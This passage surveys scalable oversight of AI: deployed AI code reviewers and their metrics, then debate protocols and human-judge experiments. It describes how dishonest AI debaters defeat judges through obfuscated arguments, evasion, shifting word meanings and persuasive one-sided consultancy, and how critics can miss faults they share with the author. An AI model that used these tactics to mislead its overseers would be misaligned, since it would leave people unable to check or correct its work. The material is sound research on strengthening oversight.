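Software companies now use AI critics on a large scale. A programmer submits a proposed change to a codebase, the critic attaches comments to particular lines, and the programmer or a colleague decides what to do about them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding system. The reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a short snippet. With this access, a GPT-5 model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI.

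The OpenAI team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. For the automated checks used in training code-writing models, the team prefers to catch more bugs and accept more false alarms, since nobody has to read them.

When the reviewer comments on a change at OpenAI, the programmer alters the code in response 52.7 percent of the time. Over 80 percent of users' reactions to its comments are positive. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar tool, in which several AI agents look for bugs and try to filter out false alarms before posting. After Anthropic introduced the tool, the share of changes at the company that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect.

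The companies reported these figures about their own products, and the figures measure different things. A programmer may leave the code alone because a comment is wrong or trivial, or because she is in a hurry. If an engineer ignores a bad comment without marking it as incorrect, it isn't counted as a false alarm. The increase from 16 to 54 percent shows that changes get more comments, but it doesn't measure how many bugs go undetected.

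Acceptance varies widely elsewhere. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko, where developers resolved 73.8 percent of automated comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives a figure near 40 percent for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written rules. Earlier research cited in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that 60 to 70 percent of comments written by language models went unresolved. "Resolved" is also ambiguous, because a developer can apply a suggested edit or close a comment thread without repairing the problem, as the paper that cites the Beko figure points out.

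There is less evidence about the quality of the finished review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) followed software projects as they adopted AI reviewers. In the early adopters, language models took part in an average of 91 percent of reviews. These projects showed more signs of poor reviewing practice than before and did not complete reviews significantly faster. Projects that adopted AI more gradually, or waited for the newer agents, completed their reviews faster.

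According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The figure is useful because those bugs had got past the company's existing checks. But it comes from known failures, so it doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes at OpenAI now need later bug fixes, but they don't say how many fewer. Neither company has published a comparison of how accurately people approve or reject changes with and without the critic.

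### Running the check

Whoever sets up such a check has to decide how many of the critic's comments the judge should see. Trębacz and colleagues suggest weighing the expected benefit of each comment against its expected cost. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what the judge saves by catching the problem, V is the cost of checking the comment and F is the damage done by a false alarm, the comment is worth showing when

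pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

which is the same as p > (V + F) / (S + F). Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If catching the problem saves an hour, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 21 percent chance of being right. If catching it saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75 percent. A possible fault in a safety calculation deserves the judge's attention even when the critic is probably wrong, and a remark about style may not deserve it even when the critic is right. The same critic can therefore need different settings for different jobs. Anthropic's tool, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, labels each finding by severity and lets users change what it flags.

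The judge won't be able to verify some comments. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't their own. Accepting such comments on trust lets the critic decide the verdict, but dismissing them may discard correct objections. It seems better to ask the critic for something the judge can check, such as a quotation, a worked counterexample or a test that the program fails. If the critic can't supply one, the judge can pass the comment to someone who knows the system, or record it as unresolved and withhold approval if the alleged fault would be serious. A longer explanation from the critic is a poor substitute for checkable evidence, since explanations can persuade people without helping them check.

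A failing critic is hard to spot because it may produce a short, clean report, just as a good critic does on sound work. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. To check the critic, teams can add solutions with known flaws to the queue and count how many it catches, and add sound solutions to see how often it invents a problem. This test needs many cases, since a critic that catches 18 of 20 planted flaws could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Planted flaws also differ from natural ones, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge, so someone should closely examine a random sample of real solutions before reading the critic's comments.

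When the same model writes the work and reviews it, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. OpenAI has no direct measure of this, so it compares how its reviewer does on code written by Codex and by people. Programmers changed the code after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and after 53 percent of those on human-written changes. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight isn't weakening. However, when the team cut the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known bugs declined faster on Codex's code than on human code.

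Faults found later are the most informative, if someone traces each one back to its review. If the critic didn't mention the fault, it needs better training or more access to the system. If the critic mentioned it but the judge dismissed the comment, more training for the critic won't help much. The more likely causes are too many false alarms in the critic's list or a claim the judge couldn't check.

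## Having two AIs argue before a judge: how debate works

A written critique leaves the judge to decide alone whether each objection holds. In a debate, another AI answers the objections, and the judge picks a winner after reading both sides. Suppose one AI, Alice, tells the engineer that the pumps meet the safety rule, and another, Bob, says they don't. Bob points out that step 7 treats the pumps as independent although they share a power supply. Alice replies that each pump has a backup battery. Bob quotes the wiring diagram, which shows a battery on only one of them. The engineer can check the diagram in a minute, and she didn't have to think of the batteries herself.

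### From question to verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The procedure has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who "said the most useful true thing".
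5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training adjusts each debater to win more often.

The rewards are opposite because nobody has an independent measure of honesty. If both debaters could earn a reward for seeming honest, they could settle on the same lie. But neither is forced to lie, since they choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. (Most experiments assign one debater a wrong answer, to test whether the honest side wins.)

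Speaking first or last may give a debater an advantage. To avoid this, the debaters can make their statements simultaneously, which treats them equally but may make it harder for them to learn to debate well. They can also debate twice, switching the order the second time, but this doubles the judge's reading.

A debate follows one line of argument. Bob never mentions that step 4 rounds too early, because his objection about the power supply is enough to win. He needs to refute only one point that Alice's answer depends on, and the judge should not give her credit for her other eleven steps. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a side loses marks for every argument it leaves unanswered. Following one line of argument keeps debates short. The full case for an answer includes every possible objection, every reply to it and every reply to that, which is far too much to read.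 If both debaters choose their best points, the one exchange that the judge reads is evidence about all the others.

### Why honesty might win

The proposal depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie when both sides argue as well as possible. A liar has to keep the story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. If the premise holds, a lie loses to a good opponent, so each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues hoped that training a model against a copy of itself, the method that produced superhuman Go programs, would teach it this strategy. The trained model could then answer new questions without a debate. They also hoped it would be about as capable as a model trained without this safeguard.

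They stress that the premise may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their own very simple test of it, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. In the debate, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9 percent of images, even though the liar got credit if any of the nine false digits could win. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's share fell to 74.4 percent. Committing to an answer makes lying harder because the liar can't change its answer to suit what the opponent has revealed.

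### A thousand lines and one check

Suppose Alice says a ledger with 1,000 lines totals £482,350, and Bob says it totals £482,440. The judge has no time to add up the ledger, so she asks each of them for the totals of lines 1 to 500 and lines 501 to 1,000. They agree on the first half and differ on the second. She then asks them to split the second half, and they continue until only one line is in dispute.

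| Splits so far | Lines in dispute | Alice's figure | Bob's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,000 | £482,350 | £482,440 |
| 1 | 501–1,000 | £242,250 | £242,340 |
| 2 | 501–750 | £121,700 | £121,790 |
| 3 | 501–625 | £60,310 | £60,400 |
| 10 | 618 | £450 | £540 |

Ten splits are enough because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one line. A ledger of a million lines would need only twenty. The judge looks at line 618, which reads £540, and Bob wins. Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a claim about how many prime numbers there are below a huge limit. There, the judge ends up testing one number.

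The judge needs very little skill. At each split she checks that a debater's two new figures add up to the old one, and at the end she reads one line of the ledger. But she has to trust that the ledger is genuine, because she can't settle a debate about a document that either side could have forged. She also relies on the debaters to dispute every false figure. If both make the same mistake about line 200, neither will dispute it. Using the same model for both sides makes them equally strong but also makes shared mistakes more likely.

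The verdict doesn't prove that either total is right. The error in line 618 means Alice's total can't be trusted, but Bob may also have made an error on another line. If line 618 had read £450, the judge would have learned only that Bob had failed to expose an error. That is good evidence for Alice's total if Bob wanted to win and could have found any error in it. It is almost no evidence if Bob was choosing halves at random, because he would then reach a single false line only about once in a thousand debates.

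### What perfect debaters could settle

The ledger is an easy case, because the judge could have added it up herself with enough time. In theory, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can also reach the right verdict on any question that a computer could answer using a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe.

To make this exact, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice argues for "yes" and makes statements x₁, x₃ and so on, while Bob argues for "no" and makes statements x₂, x₄ and so on. H outputs 1 if it sides with Alice. She can be sure of winning on question q exactly when

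∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on until H sides with her.

The range of questions that H can settle grows with the number of statements. With no statements, H has to answer the question alone, which it can do for problems in the class P. With one statement, Alice can supply a solution for H to check, which covers the class NP. Each further statement is believed to add harder problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer.

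An amateur Go player, for example, can't tell which side should win by looking at a half-finished game. But if two perfect players finish the game in front of her, she only has to know the rules and count the score.

The theorem assumes ideal conditions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. The judge is a program designed for the specific problem, and it makes no mistakes. A real judge may favour the side she already agreed with or lose track of a long exchange. Real arguments also rely on concepts that nobody can define precisely, and they often combine many pieces of weak evidence.

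If the debaters are simulating a process with random steps, a dishonest debater can also cheat by choosing outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely improbable together. Splitting the simulation in half, as with the ledger, won't expose this.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce perfect debaters. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one starts lying again and wins. They present the theorem as an analogy, and they don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

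### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter most. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what happened when people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters won in several ways, and the team changed the rules to stop them. When debaters were evasive, for instance, the team made them state explicit claims and settle one at a time. When debaters used a word in one sense early on and another sense later, the team introduced cross-examination. The opponent could now question a copy of the debater, saved when it made the statement, that didn't know where the debate had gone since. (With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate played the copy.)

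A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and the team could not fix the problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with known methods. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, so an honest debater knows it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater denies this, claiming that no prime factor lies below some number X and that none lies above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. If she picks one at random, her opponent splits it into two more claims of the same kind.

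This trick probably wouldn't fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find and why a failure to find them proves nothing. But debaters found similar arguments for all the physics questions the team studied, and those arguments looked much like honest ones.

A debater can defend a false claim, F, by picking a related statement, A, that has about an even chance of being true, and claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and the opponent doesn't know which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each equally likely to be the one that is false.

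Suppose we change the ledger example so that neither debater can add up blocks of lines, but Bob has seen the bank balance and knows that Alice's total is wrong. He has to guess which half to dispute each time, and in 999 debates out of 1,000 he ends up at a line where Alice is right. If her total were correct, she would be right in all 1,000. A judge who sees one debate can't tell the two cases apart. Bob can bring up the bank balance, but Alice can reply that his argument from the balance must also contain an error that she can't locate. He could also argue that her argument is obfuscated, but an expert's reasons for suspecting this may come from long experience, and the judge may have no way to check them.

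Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that overturning it would take many flaws. In complexity theory terms, limiting debaters to realistic computing power shrinks the set of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to a class called MA. In MA, every "yes" answer has a proof that is short enough to write out in full and that a fast program can check using random numbers. This restriction matters in practice because experts are often justifiably confident in things they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson.

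### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to accept this limit and have the judge check as little as possible within it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the ledger example, Alice would list every entry with a running total, and Bob would name one line for the judge to check. Alice has no vague claims left to split further, so an obfuscated argument gives her no advantage.

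The name "doubly-efficient" means that the method limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument once, and wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

A more elaborate version allows for people who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. She also has to predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If Bob challenges her, human raters consider that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction. This works when small shifts in human opinion change the conclusion only slightly. If changing the probability of each judgement by at most δ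 can change the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

These guarantees apply only if a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument and the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. The protocol works even when judges vary, but not when they are all wrong about the same thing, a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open.

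The main practical difficulty is that an argument in steps a person could check may be enormous, even when the AI reached its answer in seconds by a shortcut. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the argument can easily be too long for the AI to write at all. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to explain in advance why every part of the code works. If the debaters instead split the argument as the debate goes on, they only have to expand the part in dispute, but this makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

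### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She defends that subclaim by breaking it down further, and Bob gives probabilities for the smaller parts. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgement settles the last subclaim.

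In each round, the protocol checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave before. Alice gains in proportion to his error if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses if she predicted it wrongly. In the last round, the human verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

In the ledger that nobody can add up, Alice might divide the 1,000 lines into ten blocks. Bob knows that one block is wrong but not which, so he says each is 90 percent likely to be right and that they can't all be right. Alice can pick a block and say 90 percent is too low. She'll usually be correct, but Bob is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. If she divides that block into ten, he gives each part a 99 percent chance of being right and is off by only one point. Under the old rules, Bob lost if neither side could find the flaw in Alice's argument, but now Alice loses if neither side can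 find a serious error in Bob's probabilities.

The drawback is that Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. Even if her total is correct, he can say that each block is 90 percent likely to be right and that there must be an error somewhere. His probabilities are wrong by the same small amounts as before, so she gains hardly anything by exposing them. The protocol can't distinguish between the two cases, and Bob wins in both.

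An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every subclaim being exactly right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. Suppose that each subclaim's correct answer is changed with a probability of at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of making such changes,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε

A small ρ means a stable argument. The ledger with ten blocks has a ρ of 10, because a 10 percent chance of error in each block is enough to make an error somewhere certain. The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. To deny the claim, Bob has to be off by about 25 percentage points on the typical favourable study, which is a large enough error for Alice to expose.

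Stability also affects how many debates training takes. If Bob picks at random among ten subclaims at each of three levels, he finds a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. Ignoring constant factors, prover-estimator debate would give a useful training signal after roughly 4³, or 64, debates with a ρ of 4, but would be no better than random search with a ρ of 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest Alice who has a stable argument, and who knows the answer to every subclaim in it, can earn at least a certain reward on average against any Bob. And for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her reward low with computing power not too far above hers. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can cost the judge a true answer but shouldn't lead her to accept a false one. (They corrected the main theorem in July 2026, after finding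 a mistake in how an earlier version defined stability.)

However, "not too far above" includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, that is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him with a procedure that needs the right answers, so nobody could run it on questions that are too hard to check, and ordinary training would have to find him another way. Finally, the guarantees are averages over many questions and concern what training rewards, so a judge could still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

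Many important arguments are unstable. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and the engineer's calculation fails if the pumps aren't independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and leave the less exact subclaims to debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with no opponent, in which a single AI proves its answer to a judge who can consult human judgement.

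### How much the judge has to read

The PSPACE theorem shows that a judge with limited time can reach the right verdict, but a polynomial-time judge might still have to read a very long transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the transcript she needs to read. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, in the question's data and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

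The judge needs to read very few bits, even when the computation is long. Suppose the answer comes from a computation with m steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's step number, which takes log₂ m bits, then Alice's result for that step and the two bits that went into it, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits. That is 13 bits for a thousand steps and 23 for a million.

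This method also works for longer debates. After the debaters argue in the usual way, Alice writes out each step of the computation the judge would have to perform to reach a verdict on the transcript. Bob points out a mistake in it, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the data, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of limited length that the computer may use for all questions of the same length.

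The judge can't read much less than this. If she reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are at most about 2^ℓ different bits she could end up reading. If the answer could depend on any of n bits, she must be able to read any of them, so ℓ has to be at least log₂ n. Letting her choose at random and accept some errors lowers this minimum by no more than about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs around 20 queries for a million bits of data, however complex the problem is. This is the minimum for a question in which every bit matters, and a constant factor in the theorem can raise it. By the formula above, a computation of a trillion steps could take up to 43 bits, which is still very few.

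These numbers don't translate into minutes of a person's time, because deciding whether two pumps fail independently takes understanding that reading a bit doesn't. *Debate is efficient with your time* also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so its result doesn't address obfuscated arguments. It leaves open whether the count stays low for realistic debaters, and whether debates between language models behave this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses a measure closer to human effort. It treats human judgement as something the judge can consult one question at a time, and looks for protocols that need few such questions.

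## Whether debate helps human judges

The theory of debate assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. To test whether debate helps real people, researchers give a judge questions whose answers the researchers know. Each question has one right and one wrong option, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Each debater defends one option, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the right one.

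### What the comparisons can show

The debaters need to know something that the judge doesn't. Many experiments create this information gap by letting only the debaters read a source text, often one of the QuALITY stories. The judge sees the question, the two answers and any passages the debaters quote. Software checks that each quotation comes from the text, so neither side can invent evidence. This gap is easy to create, but it represents only one way an AI can be ahead of a person. The engineer with the pump solution can read all twelve steps but needs help to see what is wrong with them, and an experiment with a hidden story doesn't test whether debate gives that kind of help.

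The simplest comparison is with a judge who answers without a debate. If she hasn't read the story, she can do little better than guess, and almost any source of genuine quotations from it would help her. If she does better with a debate, that shows she received useful information, but the arguing itself may not have helped.

Comparing judges' accuracy in debate and in consultancy shows what an opponent adds, because the judge hears from an expert in both. In the version of consultancy established in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a single consultant argues for one answer, which the researchers pick at random, and the judge can question the consultant. Michael and colleagues intended this to represent a worst case of training on human feedback. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging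 strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend, so the judge's accuracy should be measured against the AI's own. Studies of debate with human judges have rarely made this comparison.

### Debates about a hidden story

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first two experiments, in which people wrote arguments about QuALITY stories and other people judged the arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In a one-turn debate, neither debater can answer the other's objections, so the judge has only two opening speeches to go on.

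Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates between skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The judge could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84 percent of the time in 154 debates between people and 74 percent of the time in 96 consultancies with a human consultant. If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04), just under the usual threshold of 5 in 100. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed between debate and consultancy.

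Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, quoting about a third as much new text per round as people did. Its lies were also easy to spot, so an opponent had little to add. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, and only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

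Accuracy leaves out how sure the judges were, so the team also gave each judge a score of

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50-50 at the start and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 for human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 for the other three procedures. In those three, the average judge would have scored better by stopping at once, because what she learned didn't make up for her confident mistakes and the charge for extra rounds.

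Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts, about 25 from human debates and 25 from human consultancies. In half of these consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In 46 percent of these debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, which was the most common fault. In a third, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could respond. A rule against stopping early would be easy to add. More skilled debaters would miss less evidence but would also be better at lying.

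AI debaters did much better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), where language models debated over three rounds, again with a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges got 88 percent of answers right, compared with 60 percent when they answered directly, and the accuracy of stand-in judges rose from 48 to 76 percent. Human judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues optimised their debaters to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were true, and found that this made judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues suspected that they hadn't done enough to make GPT-4 persuasive in their own study, which may explain part of the difference in results.

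### Stand-in judges and visible questions

The experiments described so far all relied on a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues used no hidden text in most of their nine tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions. In those tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was being less capable. All the judges were language models standing in for humans, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, which also played the debaters.

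Debate beat consultancy on every task. It clearly beat direct answering only on tasks with an information gap, and even there judges did at least as well when they could read the article themselves. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues write that they didn't find the clear win over direct answering that would have been strong evidence for debate. They also suggest that the models may judge debates badly because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly. If so, the result may be only weak evidence about human judges.

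Their most useful finding for oversight comes from letting the AI choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, where the AI argued unopposed, the stand-in judge was as easily convinced when the AI had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued back, the judge rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones.

### Judges who already hold a view

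People often have prior opinions about the questions that matter to them, whereas nobody has any about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged several claims from a set of 121, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancies. It cited sources over three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

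| Percentage of judgments right | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Both groups became seven points more accurate from before the debate to after it. The groups differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges slightly more accurate. This difference between the groups is uncertain, because when Rahman and colleagues allowed for each person judging several claims, they found no significant difference in how much debate helped each group relative to consultancy (p = 0.13).

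Debate also corrected no more of the mainstream judges' mistakes than consultancy did. Under both procedures, they moved from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 percent of sessions. But they abandoned a right answer in only 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of consultancies. The opponent helped these judges by stopping a persuasive AI from talking them out of right answers.

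How much that protection is worth depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, judges ended up right in 84 percent of the sessions with a truthful consultant and in 37 percent of those with an untruthful one. If those rates stayed the same, a consultant that was right 70 percent of the time would have left judges as accurate as debate did. Against a more reliable one, debate would have lost. (People might treat a consultant differently if they knew it was usually right, so this is only a rough guide.)

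### Unfamiliar science with a stronger debater

The largest recent study used a much more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. For each question, the team wrote a true and a false statement, which they did not have experts check. Each person chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. The instructions forbade looking anything up.

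In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Consultancy still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than debate produced.

A score of 41.3 percent is worse than guessing because of how the team designed the study. They wanted about half the judges to start with a false general belief, and they wrote the false statements to fit such beliefs. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will naturally doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In the debate experiment, people with a false general belief chose the right statement only 20 percent of the time at first, compared with 62 percent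 for the others.

This low start makes the gain hard to interpret. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin, accuracy would have risen from 41 to 50 percent, and the final result, 53 right out of 92, is not significantly better than that. But people don't seem to have changed their answers at random. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched away from it. With a consultant, people abandoned right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

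The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. The final scores differ by nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The procedures also differed in that people questioned the consultant but only read the debate.

Participants in two more of the experiments also read a debate and answered before discussing it. Across all three groups, 48 percent of the 324 people were right before the debate and 59 percent were right after it. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one. This gain of about ten points from a start near chance is probably a fairer summary than the headline figure, and it is much less likely to be luck.

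Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. In a separate experiment, 89 people answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6 percent on the first question and 58.4 percent on the second. They tested the second figure against guessing and got p = 1.0 after a strict correction for the number of tests in the study. This result gives no good reason to believe that the benefit carried over, but it doesn't prove that it didn't, since p would be around 0.14 without the correction.

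The paper also argues that these people were about as accurate as those who answered the question that was actually debated. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is consistent with either a full carry-over or none. A larger experiment that includes a group answering the second question without having read a debate could settle the matter.

### Several judges instead of one

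A group of judges might be more accurate than a single judge. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and counting their votes. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

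The groups reuse judgments from the other experiments, so they aren't independent evidence that debate works. Simple probability also accounts for most of the advantage over a single judge. If three judges make their mistakes independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each is right 59 percent of the time, the majority is right 63 percent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35 percent of the time, so voting makes a shared bias worse. In groups where most members started with a false general belief, the majority was still right only 42 percent of the time after the debate.

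Discussion didn't make people more accurate. After groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, accuracy fell from 63 to 62 percent, but average confidence still rose by five points. When one person discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, a change that could also be due to chance.

Juries of stand-in judges had similar problems. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Without that requirement, copies in the minority changed their answer about three times as often as copies in the majority. But discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent for panels of seven judges with different underlying models and assigned personalities. The team changed the models and the personalities together, so it is unclear which mattered.

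### When the critic knows better than the judge

Carro and colleagues also got mixed results when single AI models stood in for human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They gave stand-in judges programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. One model proposed a solution and defended it, and a critic could agree or disagree. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

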